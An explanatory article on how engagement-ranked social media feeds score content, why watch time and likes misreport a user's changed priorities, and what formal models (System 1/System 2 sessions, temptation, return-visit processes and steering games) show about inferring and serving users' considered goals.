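# Engagement-optimising recommender systems and users whose priorities change

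## How an engagement-ranked feed works, and how a user's priorities can change

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, using predictions about that person. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists social media, news aggregators, music and video streaming, online shopping and advertising among its uses. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query, so a feed is ready when the user opens the app.

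Most large social media feeds rank items mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means measured behaviour towards an item, such as watch time, clicks, likes, replies and shares. Such a feed can suit someone who opens it for entertainment, but it can also keep supplying entertainment long after she has decided she would rather sleep.

### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

A big platform holds far too many items to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so it chooses what to show in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* lists three: candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. Candidate generation makes a quick, rough cut, which on YouTube reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Scoring gives each remaining item a number for that viewer. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other purposes, such as stopping one creator from filling the screen. *Better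 Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) puts moderation, in which the platform removes items that break its rules, before these stages.

Scoring usually takes two steps. First, a machine-learned model estimates how likely the viewer is to respond to an item in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it, hiding it or watching it for a given number of seconds. The system then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the products. The sum is the ranking objective, which engineers designed the system to maximise when it orders items.

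X, formerly Twitter, has published how it ranks posts. The documentation released with its code in May (X, 2026) lists fifteen actions that the system predicts, from likes and replies to blocks and reports. A post's score is the sum of each action's predicted probability multiplied by its weight. X published the weights in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link to pass it on, and −43.2 for pressing "Not interested".

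These weights multiply the probability that one viewer will act, not a count of what other people have already done. The negative weights are large because the negative actions are rare. A 5 per cent chance of a like adds 0.025 to a post's score, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of "Not interested" subtracts about 0.043. The weights also keep changing. By early December 2026, the weight was 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "Not interested", according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the latest release by a commentator, Mick.

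A TikTok document that leaked in 2021 contains a formula of the same form. According to Gizmodo, citing the *New York Times*, the score is the probability of a like multiplied by a value for likes, plus similar products for comments, expected play time and whether the viewer plays the video at all. This version is "highly simplified", according to the document. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*. The score was meant to increase daily active users, mainly through time spent in the app and repeat visits.

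Platforms rank by engagement partly because of advertising revenue. Arvind Narayanan gives a more practical reason in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A company may care whether its users are contented, but it has no good way to measure how showing one post to one person at one moment affects that. Engagement provides feedback on every post. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, also writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that an app could ask users after each item whether they liked it, but they know of no platform that does. TikTok gets a substitute for that answer by showing one video at a time and waiting for a swipe, which lets it measure how long the viewer was willing to watch each one.

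The readings then become training data. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, gives the company data on more than half a million videos. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop that runs from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. People can react only to what the feed shows them, so today's ranking affects the data used for tomorrow's. Platforms mix in some unfamiliar items to test for new interests, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

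### Signals and preferences

Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings. GroupLens, which filtered discussion posts in the 1990s, let readers rate each post with a keystroke, and Netflix collected star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop with researchers and platform staff, explains that designers turned to clicks and purchases because few people would rate everything they read or watched.

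That was a move from explicit signals to implicit ones. An explicit signal is information a user gives on purpose, such as pressing "Not interested" or typing a request. An implicit signal is information the system takes from ordinary use, such as watching a video to the end or skipping it. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) classes likes as explicit, along with ratings and searches. Likes are harder to classify than those, though, because the user taps on purpose but the tap concerns a single clip and may take no thought.

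Moehring and colleagues replace the two-way split with four scales for how deliberate, effortful, openly stated and clear in meaning a signal is. They give long watch time as an example of deliberate behaviour but also list watch time among the ambiguous signals, so a single scale would not be enough to describe it. Someone may watch for forty minutes because she chose a long lecture or because she never got round to closing a feed of short clips.

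It can also be unclear what kind of preference a signal is evidence of. Suppose a woman watches game clips until one in the morning. Her revealed preference, which an observer infers from what she does, is for game clips. If she tells a friend the next day that she would like fewer of them, that is her stated preference. Her reflective preference is what she wants after considering her goals and how she wishes to spend her time. A stated preference need not be reflective, since people also answer pop-up surveys in a hurry. Moehring and colleagues use the term "long-term user value" for something close to reflective preference, which they define by a person's deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations.

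Lerman warns that research often treats behaviour, preference and value as the same thing. She adds that values change over time and that exposure to the feed may reshape them. She also argues, on theoretical rather than empirical grounds, that a system trained on behaviour will tend to favour quick emotional reactions over considered judgements, because such reactions are more frequent and easier to predict. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of such impulsive use, and philosophers dispute whether a person's considered wishes should always take precedence over their impulses. Both lines of work require first distinguishing behaviour, preference and value.

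### Ana's two goals

Ana, an invented user, watched comedy and game clips late at night for two years, about two hours at a sitting. She enjoyed them, and the feed suited her. The feed also collected records on about half a million videos, based on Narayanan's assumptions about clip length and skipping.

She now puts sleep and mood first. She wants better digital wellbeing, which means the effect of technology use on a person's mood, sleep, attention and sense of control, as judged by that person or measured by someone else. Her content goal is to see calmer and more instructive videos. Her time goal is to watch for 30 minutes a day, and not at all after 11 pm.

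A user can meet one of these goals and miss the other. If pottery lessons keep her up until one in the morning, she has met her content goal but not her time goal. Twenty-five minutes of game clips after dinner fits the time goal but isn't the content she wanted. Moehring and colleagues similarly separate harmful content from harmful usage, which can include lost sleep even when no particular item is objectionable.

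Suppose her feed uses a very simple score, also invented:

score = expected watch seconds + 20 × probability of a like

| Clip | Expected watch | Chance of a like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game clip | 45 seconds | 0.05 | 45 + 1 = 46 |
| Calm clip she now prefers | 20 seconds | 0.10 | 20 + 2 = 22 |

The game clip wins easily. Ana is twice as likely to like the calm one, but that brings it only one extra point, against 25 for the game clip's longer watch time. (A 5 per cent chance of a like is not unusually low. Narayanan puts the rate at which people engage with a recommended post below 1 per cent on most platforms, and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok.)

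No term in the sum represents Ana's new goal. To reverse the order, a term for that goal would have to favour the calm clip by more than 24 points. Suppose the system could predict whether she would later call a clip worth her time, and put the probability at 0.9 for the calm clip and 0.3 for the game clip. The weight on that prediction would have to exceed 40. Engineers could instead raise the weight on likes, but it would have to go from 20 to more than 500 before the calm clip ranked above the game clip, and a like is only a rough indication of whether a clip serves her goal.

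Her time goal is different because no reordering can meet it. Whatever order the score produces, some clip comes first, and closing the app is not among the candidates. If engineers added a "stop here" item, it would have no expected watch time and no chance of a like, so it would score zero and rank below every clip. Almost all working systems score items one at a time, as Partnership on AI notes, but a 30-minute limit applies to a whole day's viewing.

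Access to the time of day does not help the system much either. Moehring and colleagues include time of day among the data that recommender systems may use, but in Ana's formula it could only improve the estimate of what she will watch at half past eleven. If she has always watched longest at that hour, the scores go up.

### Three separate failures

When Ana's feed doesn't change, the cause may be an outdated profile, a missing signal or a missing term in the objective. Fixing one of these can leave the others unfixed.

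A stale profile is a summary of past behaviour that no longer fits the person. Real systems carry some old behaviour forward. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's August code, found that the system represents each viewer by combining recent interactions with a more persistent learned component. A change in what someone engages with should therefore shift what the system retrieves, but the persistent component also affects the results.

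If the weight of each record in Ana's profile halves every 30 days, a record that is *t* days old counts for 2^(−*t*/30) of its original weight. That is a half after one month, a quarter after two, and just under a tenth after 100 days. If Ana watches as much as before but now watches only calm clips, the share of game clips in her profile shrinks at the same rate, and the feed catches up with her new priorities in a little over three months. The formula doesn't need to change, because the calm clip ranks first once the expected watch time for the game clip drops below 21 seconds.

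All of this depends on Ana's behaviour changing. If half of what she watches is still game clips, because she is tired and the feed offers them at midnight, they still make up about 55 per cent of the profile after 100 days and never fall below half. Keeping to her time limit also slows the feed's adjustment to her new taste. If she cuts her viewing from two hours a day to 30 minutes and spends all of it on calm clips, new records arrive at a quarter of the old rate. Her old habits then still make up about 31 per cent of the profile after 100 days, and it takes roughly 156 days for that share to fall below a tenth.

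When the signal is missing, the change never reaches the system. Ana made her decision over breakfast, away from the app. If a game clip appears that night and she watches it to the end, the record looks just like last year's. Skipping the clip would help, but a skip is ambiguous because she may have seen the clip before or found that one dull. Explicit controls could convey more, but people rarely use them. Workshop participants who ran recommender systems told Partnership on AI that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjusted a control. The available controls may also be the wrong ones. Of the fifteen actions in X's May documentation, those that express displeasure ("Not interested", mute, block and report) all concern a post or its author, so Ana can't use them to say "nothing after eleven".

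A missing term is harder to fix, because better information does not help. If Ana typed both goals into a box and the system stored them word for word, the game clip would still score 46 and the calm clip 22, because the sum does not include the stored goals. A fully up-to-date profile would not help either. If Ana does watch game clips for 45 seconds whenever they appear, then 45 is the correct prediction, and a more accurate model would still produce the ranking she is trying to escape.

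Engineers can add terms to the ranking formula, and some have. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and Partnership on AI describes how a platform can train a model to predict such answers and weigh them alongside clicks and likes. That could serve Ana's content goal if the survey includes the right question. It is harder to see what term could represent her sleep. Stray and colleagues observe that entertaining items may satisfy short-term needs while more informative ones bring longer-term benefits, and that current recommender designs struggle with long-term outcomes. Ana learns how well she slept only the next morning, off the platform, and it would be difficult to trace a bad night to any single clip.

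## Formal models of why behaviour misreports what a user wants

A company that cannot measure Ana's sleep might still try to infer what she wants from what she does. Researchers use formal models to test whether this can work for simplified users. The modeller specifies what a user wants, assumes a platform sees only her behaviour, and calculates whether the platform can give her what she wants.

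### Two decision-makers in one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform whose only aim is to benefit its users. They leave out advertising to see whether the problem persists, and it does, because the platform still has to infer benefit from time spent.

The model represents the user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current clip. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. If a clip appeals to System 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. System 2 decides whether to continue only when the clip doesn't appeal to System 1. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing that System 1 may prolong the visit.

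Three numbers describe the content:

- Value (*v*) is the average benefit of a clip to System 2 while it is still interested.
- Span (*q*) is the probability, after each clip, that System 2 still wants more.
- Moreishness (*p*) is the probability that a clip carries System 1 straight on to the next. The word usually describes food, such as crisps, that makes people want another bite.

A fourth number, *W*, is what the user would gain by spending the length of one clip on something else.

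A session then has two phases. In the first, System 2 is getting something out of the clips. If *q* is 0.9, it has a one-in-ten chance of being finished after each clip, so this phase lasts ten clips on average, or 1/(1 − *q*). Each clip brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. The second phase begins once System 2 has had enough, and it goes on for as long as System 1 keeps responding, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) clips on average. These clips bring no benefit and cost *W* each. Adding the phases together gives:

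expected clips watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second sum is negative, System 2 does not open the app and both figures are zero.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and the platform tests versions of its feed that differ only in moreishness.

| Moreishness | Clips watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
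| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Each extra clip lowers her utility by one unit. A company that compared these versions by session length would choose the fourth, which nearly doubles viewing but removes nine-tenths of the benefit. If the feed were slightly more moreish than that, she would quit abruptly, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

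Better content can produce the same session length. With no moreishness and a span long enough for 19 clips, she again watches 19 on average, but her utility is 19 instead of 1. The platform cannot always distinguish these cases even from the full distribution of session lengths, because the formula for that distribution stays the same when *p* and *q* are swapped. If one person wants ten clips and overruns by one, and another wants two and overruns by nine, both average 11 clips and have the same distribution of session lengths. If *v* is 6 for both, the first person's utility is 49 and the second's is 1.

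Moreishness can be good for the user, since clips that grab System 1 may also be more enjoyable for System 2. If value rises with moreishness in the example, so that *v* is 2 + *p*, her utility peaks at about 14.7, when *p* is roughly 0.68 and she watches 12 clips. A feed with no moreishness would give her a utility of 10. Her sessions are longest when *p* is about 0.95, but she then watches almost 30 clips and gains nothing.

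Kleinberg and colleagues also show that whenever the feed that maximises engagement differs from the one that is best for the user, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, so Ana's pottery lessons could be drawn out in the same way.

They also prove that maximising engagement does the user little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Suppose that values stay within 0.05 of 2 and that the user's ideal session is ten clips. If moreishness never exceeds 0.1, the theorem limits her loss to about 1.2 units, out of roughly 10. If it can reach 0.9, the limit is above 19, which gives her no protection. Whether engagement is a good guide therefore depends on the moreishness and value of the available content, which the platform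 cannot observe directly.

### A change of priorities that viewing time does not register

At half a minute per clip, Ana used to watch 240 clips in two hours each night, and the 30 minutes she now wants would be 60 clips. Suppose she only ever got something out of the first 30 minutes, and hardly minded the other 90 because she had little else to do. If each of the first 60 clips had a value of 6 and *W* was 1, her nightly utility was 60 × 5 − 180 × 1 = 120, so the feed suited her.

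Then sleep starts to matter to her, and time away from the app becomes worth 40 per cent more. Her utility falls to 60 × 4.6 − 180 × 1.4 = 24, but she still watches for two hours, because neither *v* nor *W* appears in the formula for clips watched. If *W* rises to 1.6, her utility falls to −12 and she stops opening the app, which is the platform's first sign that her priorities have changed. The platform also misses her content goal, because a fall in the value of game clips leaves her viewing time unchanged until she quits.

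The formulas also suggest that break reminders would help users, though a platform maximising time spent would reject them. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder as an item with low value and low moreishness that doesn't reduce System 2's interest in real content. If one item in 20 in Ana's feed is a break with no value and no moreishness, her average overrun drops from 180 items to about 17, because System 2 can leave at each break. With *W* at 1.4, her utility rises from 24 to about 248, while her sessions shrink by two-thirds.

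Those figures depend on the strong assumptions that every clip comes from the same unchanging mix and that System 2 correctly estimates what a visit will be worth. The model also treats users as static, so it cannot represent habits that grow with use. It represents Ana "before" and "after" as two different users with the same viewing record. Other modellers have also divided decisions between the two systems. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which concerns users who try to steer an algorithm, System 2 decides whether to engage and System 1 decides for how long.

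### Temptation, and what else she could be doing

Time spent is only part of Ana's problem, since she also picks the wrong clips. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model that choice. They give every item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value she gets from consuming it, and temptation is its immediate pull. The user picks whichever option has the highest choice score:

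choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a user with a low λ mostly follows temptation. Users can always choose something off the platform, called the outside option.

One of the three authors recalls that the first DVD they ordered by post from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours. The author returned it unwatched after four months and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. Even an excellent recommendation does not help a user who chooses something else.

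Their proposed objective is therefore the total enrichment of what the user consumes, on or off the platform. In an example with invented scores, Ana has a λ of 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game clip | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Lively pottery lesson | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Calm clip | 6 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Another app, after dinner | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Going to bed, 11.30 pm | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |

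After dinner, if the system recommends only the calm clip, Ana chooses the other app and ends up with an enrichment of 1. The best recommendation is the pottery lesson, which is less enriching than the calm clip but tempting enough that she chooses it over the other app. Adding the game clip as a second suggestion would hurt her, because she would take it. Anwar and colleagues show that the harm from an extra option has no upper limit when the model includes temptation, whereas in standard theory an extra option does no harm because the user can ignore it.

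At half past eleven, Ana would choose any of the three clips over going to bed, even though going to bed has the highest enrichment on the list. The best option is to recommend nothing, or something so dull that she puts the phone down. The same conclusion holds in the paper's example of a student who is avoiding exam revision. Because this objective counts what Ana does after closing the app, it can accommodate her time goal, which her current feed's ranking formula could not.

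To use it, a platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation separately. Anwar and colleagues assume that people weigh enrichment more heavily when they rate an item than when they choose one. If Ana's ratings put a weight of 0.75 on enrichment, she would rate the calm clip at 5.25 and the game clip at 3.75, the reverse of how she chooses. If the platform knows the weights for both choices and ratings, it can calculate a clip's enrichment and temptation from its choice score and rating. This method requires ratings, which most people do not bother to give.

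The outside option is harder to estimate. In the practical version of the model, the platform learns the average enrichment of a user's alternatives, perhaps from a short survey, and assumes that enrichment is unrelated to how strongly the alternatives attract her. For Ana the two are closely related, since sleep is valuable but has little pull. The average of 1 and 8 is 4.5, which makes both the pottery lesson and the calm clip look worth recommending at any hour. The platform would have to ask about late evenings separately.

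The authors tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, and it beat four simpler recommenders, including one that used ratings and one that used clicks. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, the click-based recommender did better than the ratings-based one because it kept people away from something worse. A further test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the authors had to simulate the clicks. In both tests the users behaved as the model assumes, which favoured the method. The authors say their results fit YouTube and Netflix better than social networks, where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it. A feed that plays short clips automatically is closer to a social network in this respect.

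### Benefits that engagement does not count

A feed can serve people badly even when nobody acts on impulse, because two people who watch the same video may benefit from it by very different amounts.

An invented platform has 100 users and shows two videos at each visit. Everyone likes popular videos. When the platform shows two popular videos, each user watches one on 90 per cent of visits and gets a benefit of 1 from it. Ten of the users would get a benefit of 10 from a niche video. If the platform shows one popular and one niche video, those ten still watch on 90 per cent of visits but choose the niche one. The other 90 users now have only one video they like, and watch on 88 per cent of visits.

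| What the platform shows | Videos watched per 100 visits | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular videos | 90 | 90 |
| One popular, one niche | 88.2 | 169.2 |

The policy that maximises engagement is to show two popular videos for ever, however much weight it gives to future engagement. The ten niche fans watch equally often whether they are shown popular or niche videos, so identifying them would not increase engagement.

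A platform optimising for benefit could offer the mixed pair for five visits, record which users chose the niche video, and then give each group what it prefers. Over 50 visits, users would watch an average of 89.8 videos per 100 visits, a loss of 0.2 per cent, and the average benefit would be almost 171. The test loses few views because the mixed pair always includes a popular video.

So a large gain for a trivial loss of engagement is possible, but this one depends on a set-up in which the minority gains a lot, tastes stay fixed, two videos appear side by side, and people choose what benefits them most. Ana doesn't fit these conditions well. If the platform showed her a calm clip next to a game clip at midnight, she would pick the game clip, and the platform would group her with the majority. If her taste changed on the twentieth visit, the test would already be over. In a feed that shows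 one clip at a time, testing something unfamiliar takes up the whole screen, so it loses more engagement.

### Better inference

It may still be possible to infer utility from behaviour with more sophisticated methods. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several, most of which use evidence from outside the session.

A platform could survey people after their visits and check whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if moreishness exceeds span, and eventually rises if span is greater. A platform could also ask people how long they want to spend and compare the answer with how long they stay. Ana would say 30 minutes but stays two hours, which is enough to calculate that her feed's moreishness is about 0.994. The paper warns against making the gap itself the target, since it is zero for someone who never opens the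 app and gets nothing from it.

Some evidence of what users want comes from how they respond to design changes. If a change to the feed lengthens sessions while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish and of little use to them. People who leave as soon as a break reminder appears were probably staying on impulse. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Each inference requires the designer to assume something about how the change affects people, because the data alone don't show it.

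### Return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and two colleagues, all at Meta, go furthest in relying on behaviour. They propose ignoring what people do within a session and looking at when they come back. Their idea is that an impulsive session may bring someone back soon, while a useful one keeps bringing them back for much longer.

They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate at which a user opens the app at a given moment is:

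visit rate = μ + the sum, over all past sessions, of α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here μ is the user's base rate and *s* is the time since the session in question. The first term in the sum is the impulsive effect and the second is the utility effect. Each α is the size of an effect and depends on how well the session's content matched the user's impulsive or considered tastes. Each β sets how fast the effect fades. In the experiments β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time less than 2 per cent of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37 per cent of the utility effect.

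The platform can separate the two effects because they fade at different speeds. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, only one set of values fits a given pattern of visits, and that the standard statistical estimate approaches those values as data accumulate. The platform can then rank items by the user's considered tastes alone, which in simulations achieved the highest utility the set-up allowed. Ranking by a blend of impulsive and considered tastes, the paper's stand-in for engagement, lost almost half of that utility when the two kinds of taste conflicted even slightly.

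The proof assumes that what a session contains does not depend on when the user visited before, an assumption a working personalised feed would break because it responds to earlier visits. The method also fails if impulse and utility fade at the same rate, since nothing then distinguishes them. It also needs a lot of data. The experiment on fading rates used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions from one simulated user, which a real person visiting ten times a day would take 280 years to produce. The paper suggests pooling the records of similar users, which would help if their considered tastes are also similar.

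The method's definition of utility works badly for a user who wants to come back less. The parameter α₂ is the average number of extra visits that a session directly sets off through its utility. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, so no session can lower the visit rate, and the rate cannot fall below μ, however good or bad the feed is for the user. Suppose Ana watches a calm clip, goes to bed, sleeps well and feels no need to open the app for three days. Her session set off no extra visits, so the method gives it the lowest possible utility, the same as a session of rubbish. If another user came back night after night out of habit, the effect of her sessions would fade slowly, and the method would count it as utility.

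Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They leave long-term addictive use out of the model and accept that someone may keep returning while her long-term goals go unmet. They reply that other research has found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention, so more return visits should indicate more utility on average. That is a reasonable assumption for a whole population, but more return visits would suggest that Ana is further from her time goal. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) similarly assumes that people use a service more often when its recommendations give them more utility, although their interest declines with prolonged use.

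Ana's change of mind creates another difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues note that a user's utility can shift over time and distort the estimates, and they suggest adjusting how often the platform collects data and updates its policy. Recent data would reflect her new priorities, but there would be far less of it. A company might also be tempted to maximise return visits directly, which is close to what the leaked TikTok document describes. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform can raise its number of daily users by making each session so gripping that people return on impulse alone.

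### The current dispute, and the missing measurements

Lerman (2026) calls the general problem "functional misalignment", a structural mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise and the human goals that behaviour is supposed to represent. She argues that more data or better predictions alone won't fix it, and that a more accurate model with the wrong objective may widen the gap. Publishing the algorithm isn't enough either, because a user who understands exactly how her feed works can still spend more time on it than she wants to.

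The session model supports her argument about data of the same kind. When swapping *p* and *q* leaves every session-length statistic unchanged, a million more sessions will not reveal which user is which. Her argument is weaker for data of a different kind, such as surveys or return visits, and she lists the work on return visits among the approaches worth pursuing. She does not measure how large the mismatch is. She also argues that some values need limits on optimisation and that extra terms in the objective cannot protect them. Ana's rule about 11 pm, for example, is easier to write as a limit than as a term.

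The formal models do not supply that figure either. They prove that a well-meaning platform can harm its users by giving them more of what they watch, and they identify the mechanism. But the same equations apply whether a feed's moreishness is 0.1, where engagement is a decent guide to what users want, or 0.99, where it is a terrible one. Kleinberg and colleagues leave the properties of content on existing platforms as an open empirical question.

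Some evidence favours personalised ranking. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that consumers gained substantially, though unevenly, from personalised rankings compared with a single bestseller list shown to everyone. But economists usually estimate such gains from what people choose, and the dispute is over whether choices reveal benefit. The same paper notes that few studies examine what a user lost by following a recommendation. Researchers have measured self-control problems in social media use, but to estimate moreishness in the session model they would need to know how long people meant to stay as well as how long they stayed.

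## Formal models of a user who tries to steer the feed by behaviour

In the session model, Ana never considers how her viewing affects later recommendations. Real users often do, for example when they skip a funny clip because they don't want ten more like it. This is steering, which means deliberately trying to change what the system recommends. Since Ana's feed responds to her behaviour, steering seems like the obvious remedy. Ali Shirali works out what it would require of her in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*.

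### The steering game

In Shirali's game, the user's System 2 decides whether to engage with each item the algorithm offers, and her System 1 decides for how long. The user gets a reward each time she engages, while the algorithm gains only from how long she engages.

There are two items, and everyone spends longer on item *a*, the tempting one, than on item *b*. Some users also find *a* more rewarding, so their interests match the algorithm's objective. Others find *b* more rewarding. One person can belong to either type at different times. Shirali's example is a music listener who loves a certain singer when relaxing but finds the songs distracting at work, where calm music would be better. Ana changed type when her priorities changed. For two years she spent the longest on game clips (*a*) and found them the most rewarding. She now finds calm clips (*b*) more rewarding but still spends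 longer on game clips.

Each type of user moves first by committing to a pattern such as "watch every calm clip and refuse four game clips in five". The algorithm is given each type's pattern and how common each type is, but not which type it is serving. It offers an item, observes whether the user engages, updates its estimate of the user's type, and then offers the item that should bring the most engagement from then on. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits and the other responds.

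Occasional refusals don't change what the algorithm offers. Suppose people spend twice as long on a game clip as on a calm one. If Ana refuses 40 per cent of game clips, the expected engagement from offering one is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units of time, against 1 unit for a calm clip. The algorithm will therefore keep offering game clips, even if it has identified her user type correctly. To change this, she has to engage with less than a share *k* of them, where *k* is the expected engagement length of a calm clip (*b*) divided by that of a game clip (*a*), or 0.5 in this example. With the 20 and 45 seconds in Ana's own feed, *k* would be 0.44, so she would have to refuse more than about 56 per cent of game clips to have any effect.

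The algorithm's first offer to Ana, before it has any data on her, depends on the other users. Suppose it looks ten steps ahead, and people who prefer game clips will also watch calm ones. Opening with a game clip gains 1 extra unit of time per step from each of those people, or 10 units per person over the ten steps. It loses only 1 unit from each user like Ana, who refuses the clip, reveals her type by doing so, and gets calm clips afterwards. The algorithm therefore opens with game clips unless users like Ana outnumber the others by more than ten to one. If they did, it would open with calm clips because users like Ana would refuse game clips, and she would never actually have to refuse one.

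### How far ahead Ana has to look

When other users dominate the default, Ana can watch game clips every time or refuse them. One refusal gets her calm clips for the rest of the session, and Shirali proves that mixing watching and refusing is never better than choosing the better of the two. Refusing leaves her worse off now but benefits her later, so her choice depends on her foresight.

The model gives each step a fixed fraction γ of the weight of the step before. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is her effective horizon, *H*. If γ is 0.8, for example, *H* is five steps. Writing r(a) and r(b) for the rewards from the two items, her options are worth:

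- Always watching: r(a) at every step, or *H* × r(a).
- Refusing: nothing at the first step, which has a weight of 1, and r(b) at every later step, or (*H* − 1) × r(b).

Refusing is better if (*H* − 1) × r(b) is greater than *H* × r(a). Rearranging gives the critical horizon:

*H* > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Suppose a calm clip is worth 1 to Ana and a game clip is still worth 0.8. Refusing a game clip to get calm ones then leaves her better off only if her horizon is longer than 5 steps. Over exactly 5 steps, five game clips bring her 5 × 0.8 = 4, and one refusal followed by four calm clips also brings her 4. If a game clip is worth 0.95, she needs a horizon of more than 20 steps.

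With a shorter horizon, Ana watches whatever comes, so in effect the algorithm steers her. Over 60 steps, this would give her a total reward of 48, compared with 59 if she refused once. In the case with the 20-step horizon, she would get 57 by watching everything and 59 by refusing once. The longest critical horizons go with the smallest losses per step, so a long one does not by itself mean that a user is badly served. If game clips were worth nothing to Ana, she would lose nothing by refusing them, and any foresight would be enough. Steering is harder for people who still quite like what they are trying to give up.

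A step can also cover more than one clip, because Shirali counts everything System 1 does after one decision to engage as a single item. Twenty steps could take ten minutes if each is a half-minute clip, or 30 hours if each decision leads to 90 minutes of viewing.

### What an extra click adds

Now suppose the app has a button that Ana can press to show disinterest. Pressing it costs her a small amount of effort, *c*, and brings no direct benefit, but the algorithm can see that she did it. She can then press the button and still watch game clips just under a share *k* of the time. Her first step brings her *k* × r(a) − *c* on average instead of nothing, and calm clips follow as before. The same comparison now gives:

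*H* > (*c* + r(b) − *k* × r(a)) / (r(b) − r(a))

| Value of a game clip, r(a) | Critical horizon, no button | With button (*c* = 0.05, *k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 3.25 steps |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 11.5 steps |

Refusing a clip informs the algorithm but also deprives Ana of something she would have enjoyed. The button helps because it lets her inform the algorithm without giving up the whole reward. It helps only if *c* is less than *k* × r(a), which is 0.4 in the first row and 0.475 in the second. Above that, pressing the button and watching some of the clips is worse than refusing outright, so she would ignore the button. For a control several menus deep, *c* might well be that high.

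Clicking the button alone would not be enough. If Ana clicked it but still watched every game clip, the algorithm would identify her type and keep offering game clips, because they would still bring more engagement. In this model a click only provides information about her type, whereas X's ranking formula subtracts points for a predicted press of "Not interested". Audits can measure how much real buttons change a feed.

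### Steering a platform that means well

Steering the feed would still burden users even if the platform had better motives. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, assume that the platform wants exactly what its users want. They also reverse the order of play, so that the platform commits to a rule and users respond to it. New users see varied content during a trial period, and the platform then bases its recommendations on what they watched.

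In the main example, a minority of users like niche clips, a majority like a different speciality, and nearly everyone likes mainstream clips. Suppose a minority user would enjoy nine in ten mainstream clips and nine in ten niche ones, and cares twice as much about later recommendations as about the trial period. Her best plan is to skip every mainstream clip, because watching one might get her classed with the majority. She therefore misses half of the clips she would have enjoyed during the trial. If the platform ignored behaviour and showed everyone mainstream clips, she would like nine in ten of them and would have no reason to skip clips she likes.

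Exaggeration also harms the rest of the group. As its members behave more stereotypically, the platform comes to expect more extreme behaviour from them and is less likely to recognise a member who just watches what she likes. Haupt and colleagues prove, for a population with two types, that each member would be at least as well off if the others stopped exaggerating. Ana could face a similar choice with comedy. She may still enjoy a little of it, but would have to skip it to get away from her old profile. Among other remedies, Haupt and colleagues propose a mode that switches on automatically for some content, with a promise from the platform not to use that viewing for recommendations. They also argue that explicit feedback is easier to interpret than viewing, since a user can give it without giving up a clip she wants to watch.

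Steering can help the platform too, at least for a while. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a user who likes horror films and a few comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, a crude recommender classes her as someone who will watch anything and fills half her feed with comedy. If she skips all the comedies, even those she would enjoy, 99 per cent of her feed is horror, so she gets more films she likes and the platform gets more clicks.

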